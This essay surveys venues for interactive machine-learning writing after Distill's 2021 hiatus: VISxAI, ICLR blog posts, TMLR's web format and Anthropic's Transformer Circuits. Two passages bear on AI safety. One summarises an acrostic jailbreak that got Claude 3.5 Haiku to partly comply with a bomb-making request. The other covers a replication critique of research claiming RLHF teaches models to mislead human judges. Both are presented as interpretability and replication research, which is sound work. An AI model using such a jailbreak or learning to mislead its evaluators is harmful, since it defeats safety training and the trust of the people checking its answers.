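# Where interactive and explanatory machine learning writing went after Distill paused in 2021

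## What did Distill do for authors and readers, and why did its editors stop?

Distill was a peer-reviewed machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021. It published clear, often interactive articles on the web when other journals and conferences in the field published almost entirely in PDF. On 2 July 2021, its editors announced a one-year break, which has since become indefinite.

Distill's founding editors were Shan Carter and Chris Olah, then both at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. At the formal launch in March 2017, they described the journal as an independent organization and named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as collaborators (Carter and Olah, 2017, in *Distill*). They argued that explanations and visualizations had no venue of their own, so the people who made them got no academic credit. Olah wrote on a blog (colah, 2017) about seeming to thrive when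 explaining other people's discoveries, and about how the work often felt illegitimate. Carter and Olah used the term "research debt" for what a field builds up when it rushes out results and neglects to explain them.

Distill stayed small. Its front page lists 32 entries, including two notices from the editors, though a few entries are "threads" that gather many shorter articles. One thread, Circuits, set out to reverse engineer a single neural network and became an early foundation for mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out the computations inside trained networks.

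### One article, with sliders

An interactive article, or explorable explanation, is a web article whose figures readers can manipulate to test an idea. When the journal *Distill* launched, steering committee member Michael Nielsen wrote in it that readers should be able to change a model, try out a hypothesis and immediately see what happens (Nielsen, 2017).

Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) comes close to that. Its subject is a standard trick for training neural networks. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, w, to shrink an error, f(w). Plain gradient descent takes repeated small steps downhill:

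w(next) = w − α∇f(w)

Here ∇f(w) is the slope and α the step size. Momentum keeps a running memory of past slopes, z, and steps along that instead:

z(next) = βz + ∇f(w)

w(next) = w − αz(next)

The number β sets how long the memory lasts, and β = 0 gives plain gradient descent. Textbooks tend to explain momentum as a heavy ball rolling down a hill. Goh objects that this analogy, though not wrong, leaves out a lot, such as why momentum allows larger steps and why it causes its own oscillations.

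The article opens with a picture of the path to the minimum and two sliders, one for the step size α and one for the momentum β. Moving either slider changes the path. Further down, Goh works through the mathematics on a bowl-shaped function, where the error splits into independent components, each with its own curvature λ. Gradient descent multiplies each component by 1 − αλ at every step, so a step small enough to avoid divergence in the steepest direction barely reduces the error in the shallowest one. In a second figure, the reader sets the step size for three components, with λ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

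How much momentum helps depends on κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100 in that figure. At the best settings, gradient descent shrinks the error by a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, or about 0.98. Momentum replaces κ with its square root, which gives about 0.82. Cutting the error a thousandfold then takes roughly 345 steps without momentum and 34 with it. Readers can get these numbers from the formulas alone, but the sliders add intuition, for example by showing that the error ripples as it falls at the fast setting.

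Building the diagram also exposed gaps in Goh's own thinking, according to an editorial the next year (Distill, 2018). But few readers explored the articles as fully as the format allowed. Several articles came with notebooks, pages of live code that run in the browser, and about 3% of those articles' readers opened one.

### What the editors did

Readers saw little of the work behind Distill's articles. Distill's editorial function, meaning what it did for authors and readers beyond hosting articles, had five parts: mentoring and editing, peer review, academic credit, a neutral place to publish, and criticism after publication.

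Mentoring took the most time. Most researchers lacked the design skills for this kind of article, so the editors taught them. On some early articles they gave more than 50 hours of help with diagrams, prose and the shaping of the argument. The 2018 editorial put the range at 20 to 80 hours per article, all of it volunteer work on top of a research job. Sam Greydanus, who wrote a Distill article on how programs learn to estimate future reward, recalled in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) deleting everything and starting from scratch a couple of times. Greydanus recommended the experience to future authors but told them to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper.

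Peer review was more like an ordinary journal's, with some unusual features. In its submission rules, Distill warned authors that an outstanding article often takes "100+ hours". Reviewers judged whether an article advanced the research community's dialogue, communicated outstandingly well, and showed scientific integrity, which included being open about its own weaknesses. An editor first spent one to four weeks deciding whether a submission was a fit, and outside reviewers then took one to three months. On a worksheet, they gave scores from 1 to 5 on such questions as how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results. Readers could raise problems for as long as the article stayed up. All of this went through GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults in it, and the journal made the full record public when it published each article. Anyone can still read the reviews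 of Goh's piece.

Distill helped its authors earn academic credit by giving articles what hiring committees and citation indexes expect. Each had a DOI, a permanent identifier that other papers can cite, and appeared in Google Scholar. The editors also refused work that substantially duplicated something published elsewhere, because they did not want people to mistake a Distill article for the blog post accompanying a "real" paper. By August 2018, Distill papers averaged 23 citations. The editors calculated that this would put the journal in the top 2% by that measure, but conceded that the comparison flattered a journal with only 12 papers. An author working alone cannot easily arrange DOIs and indexing. Oderinwale (2025) pointed out in *Distilling Research at Scale*, an outside assessment of the journal, that registering DOIs takes fees, stable hosting and regular upkeep of records.

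Distill was meant to be a neutral place to publish, which mattered most to authors collaborating across institutions. Olah thought a personal blog always gave its owner too much of the credit, and a company blog shut out collaborators from elsewhere. Distill's early record on neutrality was poor. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018) counted 26 authors across the first ten publications, of whom 21 were Google employees and 12 were editors. Those 12 editors were only three people, so the count must be of author credits, not individuals, but most of the credits still went to Google employees. Google also owned the web address. Two months after the article, the editors announced new procedures for bringing in independent "acting editors" when one of them had a conflict of interest.

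Criticism after publication was the most unusual of the five. Readers could file objections on GitHub, and if an author ignored a serious one, the journal might print it in the article's margin. In 2019 the editors also organized a debate about a paper that Distill had not published. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had claimed that adversarial examples, images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong, work because classifiers rely on patterns that are predictive but invisible to people. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) contains six comments from invited researchers and the original authors' reply to each. Some of the respondents spent weeks on it, which reviewers seldom do in ordinary peer review. Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at the start, independently rebuilt a central experiment and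 got the same result. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples that did not fit the paper's explanation, which showed that some of them are just bugs.

### The case for stopping

The editors explained why they stopped in an unusually frank essay, *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021), drafted by Olah, Greydanus, Nick Cammarata and Janelle Tam. In 2018 the editors had written that the journal served the community mainly by making non-traditional work legitimate, but by 2021 they no longer believed this.

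The editors gave two reasons. They had come to think that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal's name would not persuade conservative ones. They also thought the main obstacle for authors was not the lack of a venue but the effort required and the combination of scientific and design skill, which few people have.

The second reason, a shortage of skill, is better supported. Distill published twelve papers in its first couple of years, and editors spent tens of hours on each, which fits that explanation. Oderinwale, writing from outside the journal, similarly says that each article needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer. The editors offered only their impression for the claim about institutions, and Oderinwale holds institutions more responsible than they do, arguing that academics are too busy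 for work that does not advance their careers. Without a change in incentives, on this view, a journal like Distill will mostly attract people outside universities. The two explanations can both be true, since someone who expects no credit for 100 hours of work has little reason to learn the skills.

Distill's essay lists four sources of the publication's value other than journal status: mentorship, the open-source page template, excellent articles by the people involved, and encouragement and community for authors. The editors thought that running a journal got in the way of much of this.

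Mentoring was the clearest case of work that conflicted with running a journal. Help should come early in a project, from someone who shares the author's interests and takes on only as many people as they can help well. But a journal's editors have obligations to everyone who submits, and they first see the work after its foundations are set. They also have to accept or reject the work of people they have coached, a position the 2018 editorial called "paralyzing". The editors dropped their formal mentorship policy that year, yet in 2021 they still described feedback and mentorship as the largest thing Distill did.

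Heavy mentoring caused another problem, because fifty hours of help can amount to co-authorship, and authors sometimes offered it. Accepting would have fairly credited the editors' work, but it would have given them a stake in articles they were supposed to judge independently. It would also have added to the number of articles with editors' names on them, which critics were already attacking the journal for.

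The editors did not apologize for publishing their own articles. Few people cared enough about interactive explanation to do it well, so many of those who did were editors, and some authors became editors later. The editors regarded the articles as a public good and regretted holding back several to avoid the appearance of favouritism. They reasoned that if a structure makes good work look corrupt, the structure is probably at fault. That is a fair point about the articles, but it only partly answers The Scholarly Kitchen's complaint that a publisher should be independent of the people it publishes. An editor who posts work on a personal site has no conflict of interest because nobody is vouching for the work.

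Several volunteers had burned out, which the essay attributes partly to conflicting goals and standards that nobody could meet. The editors had never settled how much they owed an author. As they tired, reviewing slowed until it resembled the ordinary journal process they had set out to improve on, and they were no longer sure the process was worth an author's time.

### What they proposed in its place

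The editors recommended self-publication for most articles, with authors posting research on websites they control and no outside editor deciding whether it appears. Physicists already worked largely this way through arXiv, a server that hosts papers without journal review. Self-publication is fast, does not require a paper to fit a journal's scope, and lets authors choose the format. Authors from several institutions could still publish on neutral ground by giving each article its own website. Those who wanted a venue could try VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for explaining AI.

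The editors acknowledged that journal review can catch errors and results that do not replicate, and that it saves readers time by filtering papers. It also gives feedback to junior researchers who may not get it elsewhere, and makes rival groups answer each other's criticism. Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, may also make the process fairer.

The editors replied that journals do these things inefficiently. For every paper where an error would endanger the public, they argued, thousands are read only by a handful of specialists, the same people journals ask to review them. They thought reviewers should concentrate on papers that are important or in dispute. They cited their discussion articles, where reviewers worked far harder because they felt the result would matter. But the 2019 debate concerned a paper that many in the field were already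 arguing about, and the editors had recruited some of the commenters themselves. The debate therefore gives little indication of who would check an ordinary explanatory article for errors.

The argument from informal review has a similar gap. Authors often show drafts to colleagues before submitting, and the editors found these comments quicker and more useful than formal reports, since the author is in a hurry and the reader wants to help a friend. But the junior researchers mentioned earlier are the least likely to have such friends, and the essay offers them only the hope that freed-up energy might go into something better.

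The editors also worried that Distill occupied "institutional space", and that its existence might deter somebody who could run such a journal better from starting one. Yet they chose not to hand it over, because they felt that much of its value lay in a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" and preferred to preserve the journal as it was rather than let the editing decline. Others were welcome to use the template. If Distill's presence had been the main thing deterring successors, some should have appeared after it closed, but Oderinwale, writing almost four years later, found none.

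### The last articles

After the announcement, papers already under review could still go ahead, existing threads could grow, and the editors left room for an occasional commentary. Two more articles came out, both on 2 September 2021 and both about graph neural networks, which learn from data made of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the people in a social network. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021) covers the building blocks. Its companion, *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021), ends with a playground where readers can adjust a working model and watch its predictions change.

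Those two were also exceptions in their year. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021* lists ten papers, and Olah is an author of six. The last issue listed in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* is September 2021.

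## Which peer-reviewed venues now take this kind of writing?

Authors who want peer review for an explanatory article now have three main options. VISxAI, the workshop that Distill's editors recommended, takes interactive pieces about how AI techniques work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has a track for blog posts. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) announced a web format for its papers in November 2025. Only VISxAI requires interactive figures. TMLR and ICLR allow them, though ICLR's organizers would rather authors spent their time on ideas and prose.

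### VISxAI

The VISxAI workshop has met every year since 2018 at IEEE VIS, an academic conference on data visualization. VISxAI's *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) invites "explainables", which can be Distill-style articles, notebooks of live code or another format, as long as the narrative is visual and interactive and helps readers understand a machine learning technique or application.

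VISxAI lets authors submit an ordinary paper along with the explainable, but the explainable "must stand on its own". Reviewers judge the explainable and may ignore the paper, so a team cannot leave the explanation in a PDF and submit a demo alongside it. The organizers kept this rule in 2025. Distill's stricter rule against duplicate publication served a similar purpose.

VISxAI's organizers accepted 12 pieces in 2024, including a beginner's introduction to adversarial attacks and an illustrated guide to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. VISxAI's *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025) had seven, including a visual explanation of the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. These numbers are small, but Distill took a couple of years to publish its first twelve papers.

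VISxAI takes about a month to review submissions. The deadline was 6 August in both 2024 and 2025, and authors heard back on 10 September the first year and 8 September the second. They then had three weeks to finish the final version. At Distill, the first decision and the outside reviews could take four months. VISxAI's faster schedule leaves little time for the coaching that Distill's editors gave, and there is no mention of coaching in its call for submissions.

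People who review explainables often make them too. Three of the 19 reviewers in 2025 also wrote accepted pieces, as did a member of the steering committee. This overlap is common at academic workshops, but it probably also reflects the shortage of interested people that had troubled Distill. VISxAI is more neutral than early Distill because no single employer dominates it. The four organizers in 2025 came from Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and Apple.

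Authors get modest academic credit. Each accepted piece gets a short talk, and the organizers give prizes and honorable mentions to the best submissions. The 2024 winners were the AlphaFold guide and an article on whether language models can explain their own internal mechanisms. But the 2024 call doesn't mention published proceedings or DOIs like those Distill's articles had. The talks may not be preserved either, since IEEE VIS's *VISxAI* (2025) states that the conference would not record its workshops.

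As a workshop, VISxAI is well suited to providing the encouragement and community that Distill's editors had valued. In 2025, its seven talks took up only 80 minutes of a full day, and the organizers gave most of the rest to open group discussions, a conversation with the workshop's founders and a closing lecture. In 2026, IEEE VIS gave the ninth edition only an afternoon slot of three and a half hours.

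### ICLR Blogposts

ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, started its blog track soon after Distill stopped. The track's five founding chairs published the post *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions* on 8 September 2021, six days after Distill's last two articles.

ICLR's organizers present the blog post track mainly as a way to give researchers credit for their posts. They argue that blog posts help a career less than papers do, so few researchers keep an active blog. The exceptions are mostly people with established reputations, or companies with teams of designers and writers. By 2021, Distill's editors had concluded instead that the skill and effort required held authors back more than the lack of a venue. The ICLR track addresses both problems by attaching posts to a conference that hiring committees know and asking for much less work on each one.

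The first version of the track, at ICLR 2022, accepted only posts about a paper that had already appeared at the conference, preferably the year before. Writers could not discuss work from their own institution or by anyone they had collaborated with in the previous three years. The committee checked that posts were neither too kind nor too harsh. Researchers whose paper was being discussed could comment during the review, for instance to point out that their appendix already answered an objection, but they were not official reviewers. The chairs counted accepted posts as proceedings of the track and supplied a format for citing them.

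ICLR's 2026 call for blog posts, its fifth, no longer required a post to be about an ICLR paper. A post could review past work, offer a new perspective on a familiar concept or technique, discuss a problem such as reproducibility, or analyse the effects of AI on society. It could also present a research idea that didn't work, which few conferences would accept as a paper.

The organizers also relaxed the conflict-of-interest rules. Authors now declare conflicts, and reviewers judge whether the post is critical and objective enough despite them. Authors still may not use a post to advertise their own or their lab's earlier publications. The change lets in people with inside knowledge of a subject, but reviewers now have to detect bias that the 2022 rules mostly kept out.

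The organizers want to avoid heavily engineered posts, citing Distill's "100+ hours" standard, and to encourage "ideas and clear writing rather than dynamic visualizations". Yet the posts look a lot like Distill articles. The sample file in ICLR's submission guide uses a layout named "distill", and authors get a folder for interactive figures. Authors write in Markdown, but they can also write the whole page in HTML, which the guide warns is at their own risk.

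Reviewing is double-blind in principle. Authors remove their names, but they submit by adding files to a public GitHub repository, which builds the web page that reviewers read. The repository's history can reveal who made the changes, so the organizers ask reviewers not to look and suggest that worried authors open an anonymous account. They argue that this is no less blind than reviewing papers already on arXiv, where names are also easy to find. That is fair, but mostly because anonymity was already weak. The organizers also wanted authors to be able to check the page before review, because many posts in 2022 needed reworking once they were on the actual site.

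ICLR (2026) lists 56 accepted posts, with estimated reading times from 12 to 84 minutes. Only one abstract, for a survey of AI agents that operate computers, mentions an interactive article, though others mention animations or visualizations. Several posts are tutorials of the kind Distill might have published, such as a derivation of a widely used method for splitting text into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Others report new research, including a post with 12 authors that describes a simple recipe for training small reasoning models. The track now seems to be partly a place for short papers in a looser style.

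Some posts still do what the 2022 chairs had in mind. Andy Arditi's post examines a finding by Park and colleagues about language models that read a random walk, a sequence in which each item is a neighbour of the last on some hidden map. The model's representations of the items come to form the shape of that map. This suggests that the model first reconstructs the map and then uses it to predict the next step. Arditi offers a simpler explanation: the model follows the rule that if B came after A before, B is likely to come after A again, and the map is a by-product of solving the task this way. Disabling the parts of the network that implement this rule hurt predictions much more than disabling random parts. Arditi also started from random representations, mixed each with those of its neighbours once, and got a similar map.

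### One paper re-examined

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) is the clearest example of the track publishing criticism, as Distill once did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

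Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had published the paper under examination, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, at ICLR a year earlier. They argued that RLHF can make a model better at convincing people it is right without making it right more often. They tested this on human judges who had only a few minutes per answer. They called the effect unintended because they had studied it in "a standard RLHF pipeline".

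Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the work. In one of its tasks, a model is given a long story, a question and two possible answers, and must choose one answer and argue for it. When they ran the original code, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the paper. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even the paper's starting model for RLHF chose B in 88.5% of cases.

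They found two likely causes in the code:

- It cut the stories to 482 tokens, although the model, Llama 2, could read 4,096. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question.
- The reward model never received the story at all. It had only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

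For their own run, they gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, the level of random guessing.

Because Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, they ran a control with the new model and prompts but with the stories cut and withheld as before. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Their summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text, but the control shows that the older model, its prompts or some other setting must have mattered too.

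They also acknowledge that they reran only one of the paper's three experimental settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in a programming task, but they did not retrain the model. Their academic budget was small, and each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days. They accept the general claim that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people. The post is strong evidence against one of the paper's experiments and a good reason to distrust the other two.

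The authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long text, and that cutting long inputs is common when computing power is limited. They stood by their description of the deception as unintended, but granted that others might draw the line elsewhere. Their defence is only partly convincing, because even a hurried judge can look up a passage, which this reward model could not do. According to Chandna and colleagues, the paper also doesn't mention withholding the story or cutting the inputs, so its readers could not have weighed those choices.

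The version of the post on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, includes the full reply, while the body of the ICLR version only summarizes it. Distill printed comments and responses together in its 2019 debate on adversarial examples, so the forum version is closer to Distill's practice than the peer-reviewed one. The forum version went up on 1 December 2025, six days before the ICLR track's deadline, so any reviewer who had read it would have recognized the submission.

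ICLR's review gave the failed replication a place that the forum could not offer, on the programme of the conference that had published the original paper. ICLR lists the post among its 2026 posters.

### TMLR Beyond PDF

TMLR now takes interactive papers through Beyond PDF, a format it announced on 25 November 2025. Authors submit their paper in HTML and can include interactive figures and videos. When the journal opened for submissions in March 2022, its editors wrote that they were considering interactive submissions, since they had no printed edition to constrain them. By the end of 2024 they were testing a web version internally (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024, *2024 TMLR Annual Report*).

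Beyond PDF is a way of submitting to TMLR, so its papers must meet the journal's usual standards. Review is double-blind and takes place on OpenReview, a website that many machine learning venues use. Authors can submit at almost any time of year. TMLR's editors put "technical correctness over subjective significance", so a sound paper need not seem important to be accepted.

Distill's reviewers expected outstanding communication as well as scientific integrity, a higher standard for presentation than TMLR's. TMLR rewards clarity mainly through its "Featured" badge, which, according to its *Accepted papers*, is for very good papers whose contributions are "novel, clearly explained, and well supported". A correct paper with dull figures can therefore get in. Because the journal is meant for original contributions, a beautiful explanation of something already known may have a harder time. TMLR's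 *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* do include both new approaches to visualization and surveys that draw new connections in the journal's scope, and an article like Goh's on momentum would probably have to qualify on one of those grounds.

TMLR is also far bigger than Distill was. Cho and colleagues counted more than 900 papers in 2024 and about 150 submissions a month. The journal accepted 69% of the papers that completed review, or 51% counting those that editors rejected at once or authors withdrew. The median time to a decision for conference-length papers was 97 days, somewhat less than the four months that a slow review at Distill could take. The journal's editors often complained that responsive reviewers were hard to find. With so many submissions, nobody at the journal is likely to spend 50 hours helping an author with diagrams.

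For academic credit, TMLR is the strongest of the three venues. It entered Scopus, a large index of academic journals, in January 2025. Cho and colleagues recalled that some universities, including ones in South America and Europe, count only indexed publications. Reviewers and editors can also select TMLR papers for presentation at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML, the three leading machine learning conferences. Distill originally aimed to have interactive articles count as "real" papers, and TMLR is now a large journal that will treat them that way.

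TMLR also offers critics a way to publish. It gives a badge to papers written mainly to reproduce other people's published work, provided they add something beyond verification. It awarded 22 of these badges in 2024, up from eight in 2023. Writing a full paper and taking it through review is slower than filing an objection on GitHub, as Distill's readers could, but it earns the critic a publication.

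It is harder to tell how many authors have used the web format, because none of TMLR's badges identifies such papers. More than a hundred papers on its list date from August 2026, nine months after the announcement, and each links to a PDF and has no label for the web format.

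## How far does Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site continue Distill?

Transformer Circuits continues Distill's research on the inner workings of neural networks and its style of article, but it isn't a journal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its interpretability research there since December 2021. On the site's front page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team explains that it "would have submitted to Distill" before the hiatus. Instead it published its work itself, as Distill's editors had recommended five months earlier, and followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had built websites for projects such as *World Models*.

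The team took its research question from Distill too. The Circuits thread had reverse engineered a model that classifies images, and Anthropic wanted to do the same for the transformers behind chatbots. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) began with models of one or two layers, when GPT-3 had 96. Chris Olah, one of Distill's two founding editors, was the contact for that paper. The other, Shan Carter, later joined the team, and both signed a hiring notice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024).

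The site's pages resemble Distill's, with a table of contents, a publication date, citation details and interactive figures. Along with its first paper, the team released PySvelte, a tool for building interactive diagrams from Python, the language most machine learning researchers use.

### Papers, notes and updates

The full papers on Anthropic's site are long and heavily illustrated, like Distill's, but the team also publishes notes that it labels "informal" or "preliminary". Since 2023 it has also published Circuits Updates, which collect small results. *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". They include early work that may become a paper and minor points that the team doubts it will ever write up.

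Distill would have published few of the Transformer Circuits updates. Its editors wanted to reduce research debt with polished explanations, while the updates are for researchers already working in the field. But the updates do make public some results that would otherwise stay inside Anthropic.

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed, has 54 items from December 2021 to 6 July 2026, not counting a link to the old Distill thread. The count below adds three later items, and its 2026 figures are minimums.

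| Year | Circuits Updates | Papers, notes and other items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2022 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2023 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2024 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| 2025 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 2026 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Transformer Circuits lists 57 entries, compared with 32 on Distill's front page, but much of the difference comes from short pieces. In 2024, the team published eight updates, three preliminary notes, an essay on qualitative research and only one full paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Two of the 2025 entries are links to another Anthropic blog.

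### What readers can check in an interactive graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from March 2025, shows what the team gains by publishing on the web. It investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrives at its answers. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) highlighted the paper's finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

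The paper's main tool is the attribution graph. The researchers first break the model's activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something a person can recognize, such as mentions of bombs. For a single prompt, the graph shows which features were active and how they influenced each other and the next word. The researchers group related features under a label. Readers of the web version can open a feature, see the passages that activate it most and decide whether the label fits, while readers of a PDF would have to trust the labels in the finished diagram.

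One of the paper's cases is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The prompt was a request for instructions to make a bomb, with the word "bomb" hidden in the first letters of other words, and the model partly complied. According to the paper, the model had identified the subject as bombs but not yet as *making* bombs, and it refuses only once it makes that connection.

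A month later, in the April 2025 update, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey looked at a failed version of the jailbreak that simply spelled out the letters B O M B. The model refused, yet they found no features in the graph that seemed specific to making bombs. If the graph was right, changing "make" to "detect" should not matter. When they made the change, the model refused that harmless question too, with the same first sentence. They could not say why it refused, because tracing the refusal back led mostly to "error nodes", the parts of the computation that the method can't explain.

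Readers who opened every feature in these graphs would have found a few that appeared to be about making bombs, a problem Chen and Lindsey raised themselves in an appendix. The team had labelled the features using internal data, but the examples shown to readers came from a narrower open-source dataset and were misleading. When Chen and Lindsey tried more varied prompts, one "bomb" feature responded more strongly to a username containing "bombayrocks" than to "How to make a bomb".

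A reader with a PDF could not have noticed the discrepancy. But an outsider who did notice it could not investigate further, because only Anthropic could measure Claude 3.5 Haiku's features on new prompts.

### A 2026 article

The team still builds articles this way. In July 2026 it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude keeps a small set of concepts available to reason with and talk about, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems at once.

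To find these concepts, they built the "Jacobian lens". A language model processes text in layers, and at each position in the text, layer ℓ holds a long list of numbers, h(ℓ). The lens estimates how a small change to those numbers would affect the final layer, at the same position t or any later position t′:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over positions and 1,000 sample prompts. It is meant to separate what the model is generally disposed to say from whatever happens to matter in one prompt. The researchers then convert the result into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary:

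scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h(ℓ)))

W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words give a readable summary of what the layer contains.

The article includes the interactive viewer that the team used in its own research. The example prompt asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Claude's written answer contains only the count, but the viewer shows "halfway" and "done" among the top words at intermediate layers. Readers can select a word and follow its rank through every layer and position, and can see that roughly the first third of the layers gives mostly noise. Seeing all the layers helps readers judge whether the team chose the one layer that suits its argument, at least for the prompts provided.

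A word the lens detects could be a by-product that the model never uses, so the team also altered the concepts directly. Anthropic's shorter summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the model's processing between the two. When the researchers replaced that concept with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

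### Who reviews the work?

No outside editor decides what appears on Transformer Circuits. Some updates name an editor, who is a colleague of the writers. In *Circuits Updates*, Harish Kamath edited the May 2026 update (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), and Turner edited a June update that Kamath co-wrote (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026). The October 2026 update names no editor. Colleagues can catch errors and improve the writing, but they share an employer with the writers and often a research programme.

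For some larger papers, the team also seeks outside comments. The first paper has a section for them, and the July 2026 paper came with three commentaries by seven invited experts. The neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory that inspired the paper wrote one of the three (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

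Comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache changed the paper, through the kind of exchange Distill's editors had hoped for. Over several rounds in May and June, they questioned whether concepts enter Claude's workspace all at once, as global workspace theory says they do in people. They also thought 25 simultaneous concepts was a lot, since most estimates of human working memory are three or four. Anthropic was still revising the paper, partly in response to their queries, and added analyses of both points. When the evidence was ambiguous, the model's later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. The 25 concepts also overlapped, and amounted to about six coherent ideas.

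In the second commentary, four AI consciousness researchers were less convinced and judged the case for a global workspace inconclusive. In the classic theory, the workspace broadcasts to separate modules. Anthropic had not shown that Claude has such modules, so the researchers found it unclear what "broadcast" would mean in Claude.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the results. Using an advance draft, Nanda and two junior researchers built the lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They confirmed the core claims, though several effects were weaker. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thought this might have been because the team made mistakes or because the model was less capable. On factual questions that needed two steps, replacing the final answer always worked better than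 replacing the intermediate step, the reverse of Anthropic's finding in Claude. Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy.

This is more work than most journal reviewers do. But Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could reject the paper. Nanda had also been a core contributor to the site's first paper while at Anthropic, so he was not a complete outsider. Distill's editors had argued that comments from friendly colleagues are often better than formal reports, and these commentaries support that view. This kind of review favors well-known laboratories, though, because most authors can't get seven experts to read a draft.

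Corrections are informal too. The April 2025 update included a study of the ten most frequently active features among the 30 million in one of the team's tools. Three days later, the team added a note thanking Nanda for pointing out two related papers, which had found that such features tend to come in opposing pairs. The team compared its own features and did not find this pattern.

The team also sometimes revisits its own claims. In 2025 it suggested that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were "interference", a useless by-product of fitting too much into a limited space. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) acknowledged in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this suggestion had come "without further evidence", and they trained a one-layer model in which they could study such connections properly.

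### One company's research on its own models

Transformer Circuits depends on one company even more than early Distill depended on Google. Anthropic chooses the questions, edits the articles and publishes them, and many of the articles concern models whose internals nobody else can inspect. The company also has a commercial interest in how people see Claude. The founding statement raised the possibility of collaborations with other institutions, which might have made the site more neutral. But the first paper, the August 2026 article by Turner and colleagues, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) all list Anthropic as the only affiliation. The Anthropic Fellows Program brings in some newer researchers, but under the company's name.

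The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a related complaint about the July 2026 paper in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that the difference between press releases and research was shrinking, and that the paper was too big for a commentator to answer in good time. He also called its method unfalsifiable as a way of tracking consciousness, which is only partly fair, since Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. His complaint about size is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic published its own summary on the same day as the paper, and few outsiders could have checked the experiments before forming an opinion. The commentaries Anthropic published alongside the paper help, but Anthropic chose them itself.

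Anthropic's best reply is that it gives outsiders the means to test its methods. *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter from Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' internals, credits the company with open-sourcing its circuit-tracing tools and spending significant time helping other organizations use them. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied circuit tracing to a mechanism that was already understood. For the Jacobian lens, Anthropic released code and arranged a public demo on open models. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey present an improved lens that incorporates an idea posted on LessWrong, again with code and a demo.

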